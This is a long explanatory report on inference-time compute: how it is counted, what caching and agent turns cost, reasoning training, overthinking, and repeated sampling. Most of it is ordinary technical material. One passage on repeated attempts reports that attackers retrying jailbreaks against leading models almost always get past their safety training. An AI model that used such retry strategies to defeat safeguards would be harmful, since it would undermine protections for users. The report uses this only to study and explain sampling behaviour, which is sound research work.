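# Inference-Time Compute: How AI Systems Gain Capability by Computing More per Question, and What Follows for Safety

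## What inference compute is and how to count it

Inference compute, which many researchers call test-time compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses while it answers a question or carries out a task. Training compute is the computation used to produce the model, and for years it was nearly the only thing language-model developers tried to scale. Answers were cheap. *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, puts the cost of a ChatGPT query without reasoning at under a penny. Developers have since built models that reason at length before they answer, and they run models as agents, which call tools, read the results and continue working for hours or days.

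The same model does better on many tasks when it gets more of this computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found such gains in cybersecurity, mathematics and work at a computer terminal, though their size varied a good deal between benchmarks. The improvement comes after training, and whoever runs the model decides how much computation to buy. That amount is hard to count because a budget of 100 million tokens can stand for very different amounts of arithmetic, and for bills that differ by a factor of seventy.

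### What happens when a model answers

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has fixed. It reads and writes tokens, units of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian research institute imec, says that tokens can also be spaces, punctuation and symbols, and that a single vocabulary covers both human and programming languages. The model's context is the text it can take into account when it produces the next token: the question, any documents supplied with it, the model's own earlier output and the results of tools.

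The model runs one forward pass to produce each token. The network turns its input tokens into lists of numbers, multiplies these by the weights in one layer after another, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the context and starts the next pass. An answer of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand passes.

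A standard network uses the same layers and the same number of weights in every forward pass, whether the next token completes a stock phrase or answers a difficult arithmetic problem. The usual way to give a hard question more computation is to have the model process more tokens.

### Operations per token

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a fuller formula:

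operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

Width here means the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. The second term covers attention, the step in which the network compares each new token with earlier ones in the context, and no term covers difficulty.

N has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which hold many groups of weights and send each token through only a few of them. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token. One token therefore takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ operations, about a nineteenth of what it would take if all the parameters were active.

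Take a model with 50 billion active parameters and set its work beside a training run of 10²⁵ operations:

| Tokens processed | Operations | How many would equal the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹¹ | 100 trillion |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | 100 billion |
| 10 million | 10¹⁸ | 10 million |

Training takes more computation per token, about 6N operations, because the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes roughly twice the computation of the forward pass. The same model would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 33 trillion tokens of training text. These ratios compare only amounts of computation. Experiments are needed to find out how much extra training a longer answer can replace.

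The 2N rule leaves out attention, which Kaplan and colleagues could neglect because most of their training runs used contexts of 1,024 tokens. In a network with the proportions they took as standard, attention adds as much compute as the 2N rule counts once the context length in tokens reaches twelve times the network's width. For Llama 2-13B, an older open model with a width of 5,120, that happens at about 61,000 tokens. Beyond such lengths attention dominates, as *Self-Pruned Key-Value Attention* (2026) also points out, and Peng and colleagues list several current models that accept a million tokens. For a run that fills a context of that size, the 2N rule may give far too low a figure, unless the model's designers have reduced the compute that attention needs.

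Caching pushes the error in the opposite direction. A program that followed the procedure above literally would run the entire context through the network again for every new token. Real systems store each token's intermediate results in a key-value cache (KV cache) and compute only what is new. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that for n tokens, caching makes the work done by the main weight layers grow with n instead of n², and attention with n² instead of n³. But the cache takes up memory. For Llama 2-13B, the cache for one context of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes, so the caches for four such contexts take more memory than the model's 26 gigabytes of weights.

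### Tokens, money and elapsed time

Outsiders can rarely apply the 2N rule to the leading commercial models because the developers do not publish parameter counts. In practice, people count tokens, money or time instead.

A token count ignores the size of the model behind each token. It also depends heavily on which tokens are included, so a token budget is hard to interpret without that information. McFadyen and colleagues had to deal with this when they compared their budgets with those of published evaluations, which set limits in output tokens, turns or clock time. They converted these limits into total tokens, which gave 64,000 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 1 million for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Two software benchmarks had no token limit, so the team looked at how many tokens their own runs had used by the point where the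 published limit would have stopped them. Their own budgets, 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the main benchmarks, include input, output and reasoning tokens but exclude those of the separate model that graded some of the answers.

The price of a run reflects the model's size at least roughly, and buyers need to know it anyway, but it also depends on the seller's margin, discounts and the date. Blake Crosley's blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes prices that AISI published in July 2026 for one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack: roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices, and AISI cautions that the real cost of the open models may differ. The first version of Crosley's post mistakenly used a figure of $12,500 for a run of the same length with Anthropic's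 Mythos Preview, which came from charging every token at the output price of $125 per million. Most tokens in such a run are input, which costs $25 per million.

Elapsed time is the measure users notice, but it tracks computation least well. Ten attempts run in parallel can finish as quickly as one while using ten times the computation. Elapsed time also depends on how many requests the hardware is serving at once. A model can process a prompt in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time. During generation, the chips spend much of their time fetching weights and cached results from memory, so operators serve many requests together. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a 30-billion-parameter model on 16 of Google's chips, where a step that produces one token for each of 4 requests takes at least 2.5 milliseconds. A step for 256 requests takes about 21 milliseconds,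 which is 64 times the output in roughly eight times the time.

Time is a separate limit, because a single chain of reasoning cannot be split among machines. According to Brown, OpenAI's o1 model worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model for hours, while current scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and runs it repeatedly) work for days or weeks.

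### Why agent runs count the same text many times

An agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes a step, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the whole history becomes the input for the next turn. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) gives the total input as m × T(T + 1)/2 tokens when each of T turns adds m tokens. A hundred turns of 1,000 tokens produce 100,000 tokens of distinct text but 5.05 million tokens of counted input. With two hundred turns, the counted input rises to 20.1 million tokens.

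Providers commonly charge a tenth of the normal price for input they still hold in a cache. Under the assumptions in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, which include a charge for storage, the hundred-turn run would cost the same as 805,000 uncached input tokens, about a sixth of the price without caching.

In real work, nearly all of an agent's input can come from the cache. Peng and colleagues followed one developer who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for 28 days. The cache supplied 99.3% of the input, and the effective price was $0.57 per million tokens, compared with list prices of $5 for input and $25 for output. One developer on one codebase is a small sample, but *Agentic-imodels* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an automated research loop, with 2,846 million tokens read from the cache and 69 million fresh ones. It warns against comparing the two figures as compute consumed.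 *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the costs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 software repairs and finds that cached input was the largest item in dollars as well as in tokens, despite its low price per token.

Caching can greatly reduce the number of operations. The ten-million-token run in the table takes 10¹⁸ operations if every token is new. If 99% of the tokens come from a cache, the 2N rule gives 10¹⁶, plus whatever attention over the stored context requires. A published token total that does not separate fresh from cached input therefore leaves the operation count uncertain by a factor of a hundred. A low estimated bill does not prove that caching saved any computation, either. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) prices cached input at a tenth of the normal rate for an experiment in which the server had caching switched off.

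The total also differs from the size of the context. McFadyen and colleagues had the model summarise its earlier turns whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, so an attempt could use millions of tokens with only a small part of them in context at any time.

### Ways to spend more

There are four main ways to spend more inference compute on a question. The model can write a longer chain of thought, which is the reasoning that precedes its answer. It can make several attempts, from which a vote or a verifier (anything that judges whether an answer is right) selects one. It can work longer as an agent, using tools and their results. Or designers can build a network that passes its internal state through some of its layers repeatedly before it produces a token. With this last method, a form of latent reasoning, the number of tokens no longer indicates how much computation was done, because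 the extra passes produce no text.

Serial scaling spends compute on a single long attempt, while parallel scaling spends it on several independent attempts. In-context scaling means spending more compute by adding reasoning, tool results or earlier attempts to the context, without changing the weights. Independent attempts don't count as in-context scaling because none of them has the others in its context. Methods that alter the model during use don't count either. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes these methods as test-time learning, but stresses that many systems combine the two.

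Adaptive compute means varying the amount of inference compute with the question. For example, a system might stop as soon as three attempts agree, instead of making a fixed sixteen attempts at every question. A model that has learned to reason briefly about easy questions and at length about hard ones also uses adaptive compute. The term refers to the decision about how much compute to use, which a system can carry out in any of the four ways.

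### What a logarithmic axis shows

Graphs of performance against inference compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where moving the same distance to the right always multiplies compute by the same factor. In one of AISI's charts, each marker is ten times the one before, so the distance from 1 million to 10 million tokens is the same as from 10 million to 100 million.

On a chart with a logarithmic token axis, a straight rising line means that each equal gain requires multiplying the tokens by the same factor, so the return per token keeps falling. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same absolute amount to the success rate. Suppose that amount is three percentage points. A tenfold increase, which is a little over three doublings, then adds about ten points. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens adds the first ten points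 for 9 million extra tokens; the next ten take 90 million, and the ten after that 900 million. Whether that is expensive depends on where the curve starts. Attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI only about $10 on average, so a tester there could easily afford another factor of ten.

### The precedent of poker and Go

Game-playing programs benefited from computation during play well before language models benefited from computation at inference time. Brown, who worked on poker at Carnegie Mellon University before joining OpenAI, recalls that the annual contest between poker programs had become a competition in scaling up models. In 2015 his group's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The group then turned to search during play, in which the program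 works out a more detailed strategy for the current situation. Claudico's successor, Libratus, used this kind of search and beat top professionals in 2017.

There was a similar result in Go the same year. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength with search, but its network fell well short of that level when it chose moves without search.

In both games, the rules let a program try out a line of play and determine who would win. Most questions put to a language model can't be checked this way, and Brown asks in his slides whether some general method could serve the same purpose for them. Early attempts included prompting models to write out their steps and taking a majority vote over many sampled answers, though the benefit of voting levelled off before a hundred samples. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length.

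## Letting a model reason at greater length

The most direct way to spend more inference compute is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. Within a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so the fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another before the network produces a token. The next pass can start from the result that the token records.

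### Following a ball through swaps

Suppose a ball is under cup 2 in a row of five, and someone makes six swaps: cups 2 and 5, 1 and 3, 5 and 1, 4 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 3. Whether the third swap moves the ball depends on where the first two left it. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces 5, 5, 1, 4, 4, 3. Each number depends only on the previous number and the next swap, so the model can easily compute it in one pass. It can continue for as many swaps as fit in the context.

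A model that has to answer immediately must do all its computation within its layers. Instead of applying swaps one at a time, it can work out the combined effect of neighbouring swaps in parallel, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps take three such rounds and a thousand take ten, so a large model may still get six swaps right. But longer lists need more rounds while the number of layers stays the same, and the model can use this method only if it learned it in training.

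Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, tested a general version of this puzzle. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing among five options. Networks that learned to write out the intermediate arrangements solved the task well. Because those networks had also received more information in training, the team trained another group to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in as tokens. This group did worse than the networks that wrote out their steps, both on this task and on two others that are hard to solve in parallel.

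### What the theorems prove

Theorists describe the limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, if the number of gates grows only polynomially with input length. Earlier work had shown that transformers that answer immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit for networks that round every intermediate sum to a fixed number of digits. Given a long enough string of zeros and ones, such a network cannot even tell whether the number of ones is odd.

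Their main theorem is that, with T written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. The proof assigns one token to each gate. At each step, attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the question or from tokens already written, and the rest of the network computes the gate's output and writes it as the next token.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps:

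| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| In proportion to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

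They could not name a concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. In theory, then, a few extra words of reasoning on a long problem may add very little.

These results rest on assumptions that real models meet only in part. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. Their constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised form of normalisation, the step that rescales values between layers. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. The claim that the cups require written steps also depends on an unproved conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. Both papers show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

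According to the theory, the tokens have to contain intermediate results to be useful. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning and did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave the model extra forward passes but no intermediate results to use in later steps.

### Training on answers that a program can check

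Prompting can make a model write out its steps, but developers get much more from long reasoning when they train for it with reinforcement learning. Training starts with a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model then writes several complete responses to the question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote 16 for each, according to Brown.

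A program then gives each response a reward. For R1-Zero, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes in a later update, fixed rules checked whether the answer matched or the code ran correctly, and whether the response followed the required format. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same question. If 4 of 16 responses are right and a right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25, so the right responses score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. (The algorithm also rescales these scores.) It then adjusts the weights in proportion to

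score × gradient of log probability(response given question)

This makes every token in the better responses more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely. The updated model writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Training doesn't grade the individual steps in a response, so one that contains a mistake and later corrects it earns the same reward as one with no mistakes. If responses that include a check reach the correct answer more often, training makes checking more common. The same applies to abandoning a failed approach or trying a second method. Brown's slides show that R1-Zero's accuracy and response length rose together during training.

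R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek addressed this in R1. DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, and trained the model on them together with non-reasoning data, about 800,000 samples in all according to the survey. A last round of reinforcement learning trained the model for general helpfulness and harmlessness, with learned preference models replacing some of the fixed rules.

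OpenAI had reported similar behaviour four months earlier but kept its method private. Its announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), states that the model learned to recognise its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one failed. Two charts plot the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rises with reinforcement-learning compute in one chart and with inference compute in the other.

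On the 2024 AIME papers, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training. That difference reflects both the training and longer reasoning, and only the inference chart isolates the effect of longer reasoning. On a set of expert-level science questions, o1 improved on GPT-4o more in physics (93% versus 60%) than in biology (69% versus 62%), probably because physics questions call for longer calculations.

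These scores are now out of date. By January 2025, OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had reached 87% on AIME at its highest effort setting. But research published in 2026 still builds on the basic method of rewarding checkable answers.

### Forcing a model to continue

Soon after o1, many groups tried to reproduce it with less effort. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used no reinforcement learning in *s1*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. Software then controlled how long the model reasoned. To shorten the reasoning, the software ended it at a set number of tokens and made the model answer. To lengthen it, the software kept the model from stopping and added the word "Wait", after which the model went on reasoning.

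This forced continuation raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. That year's two exams have 30 problems in total, so the gain is two more problems solved. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that s1's rising curve comes mainly, and perhaps entirely, from the points where the software cut the reasoning short. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, with performance rising at the fourth addition and falling at the fifth.

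If a model normally needs 8,000 tokens, stopping it at 2,000 will lower its score and stopping it at 4,000 will lower it less. A curve of score against tokens will therefore slope upwards even if tokens beyond 8,000 don't help. A buyer of inference compute wants to know whether the model does better when it reasons past the point where it would normally stop, and s1 offers only weak evidence on that.

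Forcing has also failed on a model trained by reinforcement learning. *Budget Internalization* (2026) finds that training with a fixed token limit makes the model more accurate within that limit but reduces how much it gains from additional tokens. Adding "Wait" made the trained model write more but did not restore those gains. Developers now mostly rely on models that have learned when to stop, often with an effort setting that the user can adjust.

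### Why checking matters more than length

The best explanation of when extra reasoning helps comes from Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*. They start from a simple model of reasoning as a series of guesses. If each guess fails with probability p, the guesses are independent and the model can always recognise a correct one, then

chance of success after k guesses = 1 − pᵏ

If each guess independently has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right rises to 67% with five guesses and 89% with ten. However, if the model cannot distinguish a right guess from a wrong one, ten guesses are no more useful than one.

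The team tested this with Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on two tasks. One was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Finding the equation is hard, but even this model can easily check one. The other was multiplying long numbers, where the model was poor at checking its own work.

The team trained the model by reinforcement learning on each task. On Countdown, models trained with limits of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving when they had 8 to 16 times as many tokens in testing. On multiplication, 16 times the tokens improved accuracy by 2% at most. The team then taught the original model to check its multiplication, using worked solutions that contained checks, and repeated the reinforcement learning. After this, longer reasoning helped on multiplication too. Since the task and the base model were the same,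 this is good evidence that longer reasoning helped because the model could check its work, though the comparison involves one small model and simple tasks.

Setlur and colleagues also found that responses grow longer because of the training updates that lower the probability of wrong responses. These updates shift probability from short failed attempts towards longer ones, which contain further checks. When the team removed them and kept only the updates that reinforce right responses, the model's output became less varied, and long runs more often ended in repeated text. Training a model only to imitate correct solutions has a similar drawback, because it teaches the model to stop at the length of the examples.

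The length limit during training also matters, because a low limit on hard problems rewards the model for committing to an answer too early, while a very high one makes training unstable. The e3 method therefore raises problem difficulty and the token limit together. At each stage, it picks the smallest limit that lets the model finish most responses and still gain from further checking.

The team used this method to train Qwen3-1.7B with up to 16,000 tokens per response, and the model's results on two 2025 mathematics competitions kept improving when it was allowed 32,000. The open reasoning models they compared it with gained almost nothing from the same increase. The e3 model also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests that training did more than make it reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Improving at twice the training length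 was notable in mid-2025, but 32,000 tokens is far less than the millions used in agent runs in AISI's 2026 tests.

### How success falls as problems get longer

A longer problem needs more steps, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly success declines as problems get longer. They tested five models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made by training smaller open models on R1's output. The four tasks were adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets match, deciding whether a string of n digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list of n. Each model attempted 100 random problems at each size, up to n = 500, with a limit of 75,000 generated tokens.

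Success fell roughly exponentially with size:

success at size n = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν)

The start is the success rate on the smallest problems, and the floor is the rate on very long ones. ν is measured in the same units as n, and a larger ν means a slower decline in performance. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. It grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% credible interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling a model's size let it handle sums about 1.6 times as long. On the other tasks, ν also grew less than proportionally with model size.

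Accuracy would decline exponentially if every number carried the same small chance of an error that the model never corrects. On that reading, the largest model gets about 0.3% of the numbers wrong and the smallest nearly 4%. If the floor is close to zero, a model that adds 80 numbers correctly 80% of the time will add 160 correctly only 64% of the time. Laber and colleagues fit the curve without claiming to know its cause. But uncorrected errors would explain why writing more steps, though necessary for long problems, is not enough unless the model also catches its mistakes.

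The study found no clear evidence that larger models need fewer tokens. Among correct answers to the list task, doubling the list's length made the output 43% to 48% longer, and model size had no measurable effect. Larger models wrote slightly more on the bracket task at two of the three sampling settings and perhaps slightly less on the odd-or-even task. This may be because a procedure such as adding n numbers takes a certain number of steps whichever model performs it, or because training usually rewards correct answers without rewarding short ones.

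*When2Think* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. In its tests of Olmo-3, a family of open models, the 32-billion-parameter version was more accurate than the 7-billion one and used fewer tokens. The paper reports a similar trend in the R1-based family that Laber and colleagues studied. The two findings may be compatible, because Laber and colleagues counted only the tokens in correct answers, and a weak model may use many of its tokens on failed attempts. Differences between the tasks could also explain some of the discrepancy. Someone choosing between a large and a small model should therefore compare the total tokens used per problem solved, including those used on failed attempts.

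Laber and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover one model family and four artificial tasks. The five models were also built from base models that divide text into tokens differently, which complicates comparisons of length. None of the five was a leading model in 2026.

### Overthinking

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after further work has stopped being useful. Often this only wastes tokens. *ARBOR* (2026) classifies such waste in three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, answering the same questions. The waste includes deriving a result again, repeating a check that has already succeeded, and making new attempts after reaching the answer. Repeated derivations and checks were rarer in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the smallest, but no rarer in the largest. New attempts after the answer were about as frequent at every size, so a larger model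 of this kind will not necessarily stop sooner once it has the answer.

In the worst cases, the model never answers. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model that began a problem correctly, fell into a loop and used its whole allowance of 8,192 tokens without giving a final answer. A model trained with a different setup solved the same problem correctly in 451 tokens. The looping model assigned an above-average probability to every token in the second half of its output, so a monitor that flagged low confidence would have missed the failure.

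Length can also reflect a model's habits of wording. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) finds that when three small R1-based models answer mathematics questions, responses beginning with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to be longer than those beginning with "First" or "To". A long chain of thought is therefore an unreliable sign that the question was hard.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy

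Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. In the simplest task, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange and has to work out how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2, but the team inserted up to five irrelevant items between the statement and the question, either sentences with numbers and probabilities or pieces of Python code.

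The team varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning by combining phrases such as "think harder" with either a token budget or the model's own effort setting. In the natural setup, they asked each question five times without mentioning length, ranked the responses from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when the distractions were numerical, and to about 80% in the controlled setup when they were code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped the most, from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, in the natural setup with five numerical distractions. It showed no such drop in the controlled setup. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable with numerical distractions and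 improved in the controlled setup with code distractions.

In the written reasoning behind these errors, models first noticed the irrelevant details, then considered the simple answer, and finally went back to the details because they were trying to use everything in the prompt. OpenAI's models had a different weakness. When the team worded the trivial question like a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractions, apparently because the distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

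Longer reasoning produced similar declines on two other types of task. When predicting students' grades from several features, some models relied less on sensible expectations and more on plausible features that had little to do with the grades. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. The other type was logic puzzles with many linked clues, where performance fell especially when the models chose how long to reason.

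The results from the natural setup do not prove that length caused the errors. A model may write more on questions it was already likely to get wrong, so its longest answers would be its worst even if the extra text did no harm. The controlled setup reduces this problem, but models followed the requested budgets only loosely. Gema and colleagues also designed these tasks to expose failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant information in its questions, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. All the models date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for their successors.

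Changes in training can remove at least some of these declines. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's performance collapsed with longer reasoning when it had no reasoning training, and was erratic after standard reinforcement learning. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer reversed the trend. When training also penalized overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. The best length can be very short when a task mainly requires perception.

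### Signs that extra length is paying

A practical first step is to separate wrong answers from unfinished ones. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly within 8,000 tokens. If 25 of the 30 failures were still in progress at the limit, a higher limit may well help, though reading a few would show whether the model was stuck in a loop. If 25 of the 30 ended with a wrong answer, a higher limit can fix at most the other five, because the model had already stopped by itself in those 25.

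One set of long runs is enough to estimate accuracy at every lower token limit. *Budget Internalization* records the length of each response and gives credit at each limit only to correct responses that finished within it. The resulting curve can never fall as the limit rises, since a response that counts at 8,000 tokens also counts at 16,000. It can therefore show that a limit is too low, but not that a model is overthinking, when longer reasoning makes its answers worse.

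To find out whether more reasoning helps, testers have to run the same questions with different amounts of reasoning. If the model has an effort setting, two levels are enough for a first comparison. With open models, testers can force the length. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) does this by adding "Wait" until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens. The baseline should be the model's performance when nobody interrupts it. A difference of a few problems on a small test, such as the two-problem difference for s1, is too small to justify a larger reasoning budget.

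The tester can also examine the reasoning itself, noting where the final answer first appears, how many tokens follow it, and how often the later text turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. If the later text often corrects wrong answers, the checking is useful. If the answer rarely changes, the model could have stopped earlier with little loss of accuracy. If right answers often become wrong, a lower effort setting may improve accuracy and save money.

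It also helps to test separately whether the model can tell right solutions from wrong ones on problems of the same kind. If it checks solutions much more reliably than it produces them, the e3 results suggest that longer reasoning could improve its answers. If it can't tell them apart, an outside check such as a test suite is likely to be a better use of effort.

More reasoning is also a poor substitute for missing information. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports that longer reasoning is not yet effective for questions that depend on factual knowledge. When a model lacks a fact that it cannot derive, the tokens are better used to search for the fact or read a document that contains it.

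## Making many attempts and choosing among them

A user can also use more inference compute by running the model on the same question many times and keeping one of the answers. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, favoring more likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The attempts can run in parallel, and the hardware needs to process the question only once, so most of the extra compute goes to generating the answers.

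### The chance that at least one attempt is right

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a question is right. The attempts are independent, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers also call coverage pass@k. Its formula is the earlier one for guesses within a chain of thought, except that p is now the probability of success instead of failure. With p = 1%, ten attempts give coverage of 10%, a hundred give 63% and three hundred give 95%. Reaching 95% coverage takes about 3/p attempts, so a question with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many.

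Testers have to estimate coverage from a limited number of attempts. If two of ten attempts succeed, a tester might put p = 20% into the formula and get 67% for five attempts, but this shortcut underestimates coverage on average. The standard method is to take every possible set of five from the ten attempts and calculate the share that contain at least one success, which is 78% here.

### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than a question

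Benchmarks mix easy and hard questions. Suppose half the questions have p = 20% and the other half p = 0.1%. The average is about 10%, and putting 10% into the formula predicts almost complete coverage after 100 attempts. True coverage is 55%, because 100 attempts solve nearly all of the first half but only a tenth of the second. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecast based on average accuracy overstates coverage whenever questions differ in difficulty.

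Across a whole benchmark, coverage often follows a power law:

−log(average coverage) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. When coverage is high, the left-hand side is close to the share of questions still unsolved. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves that share. On a single question with p = 1%, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts cuts the chance that every attempt fails from 37% to 0.004%.

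Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how the share of unsolved questions can fall slowly, as a power law, even though the chance of failing all k attempts at any one question, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially. After k attempts, the model has solved most questions with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of questions with p below 1/k. If many questions have a tiny p, that share shrinks slowly. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% unsolved and 99 leave 1%. They proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of questions near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ and, under mild conditions, only then.

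They checked this on two sets of existing data. In one, small language models attempted 128 competition mathematics problems. In the other, attackers repeatedly tried to jailbreak leading models (get past their safety training) with 159 harmful requests. As attempts increased, the failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially, while the average failure rate across them mostly followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception because the attackers succeeded on every request within their budget, so there were no hard cases to slow the average's fall. An attacker who can retry freely is almost certain to succeed eventually, even with a 1% chance per attempt.

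This explanation also helps with forecasting, because a tester can estimate the spread of p from a moderate number of attempts and calculate coverage at larger k, instead of extending a curve by eye. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method reduced the error in the estimated exponent roughly tenfold compared with fitting the curve directly. The method still requires an assumption about the questions that the model never solved in the sample.

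### The experiment with 10,000 attempts

The power law became widely known through an experiment in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. (The first author is Bradley Brown, not OpenAI's Noam Brown.) The five tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs, competitive programming and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt was a full run with tools, the limit was 250.

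| Task | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Competitive programming | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Competition mathematics | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |

The best published system at the time solved 43% of the software issues with one attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. With the number of operations held fixed, Llama-3-8B had higher coverage (the share of problems solved by at least one attempt) than the 70-billion-parameter version on three tasks, but the larger model almost always had higher coverage on competitive programming. The Pythia models solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts.

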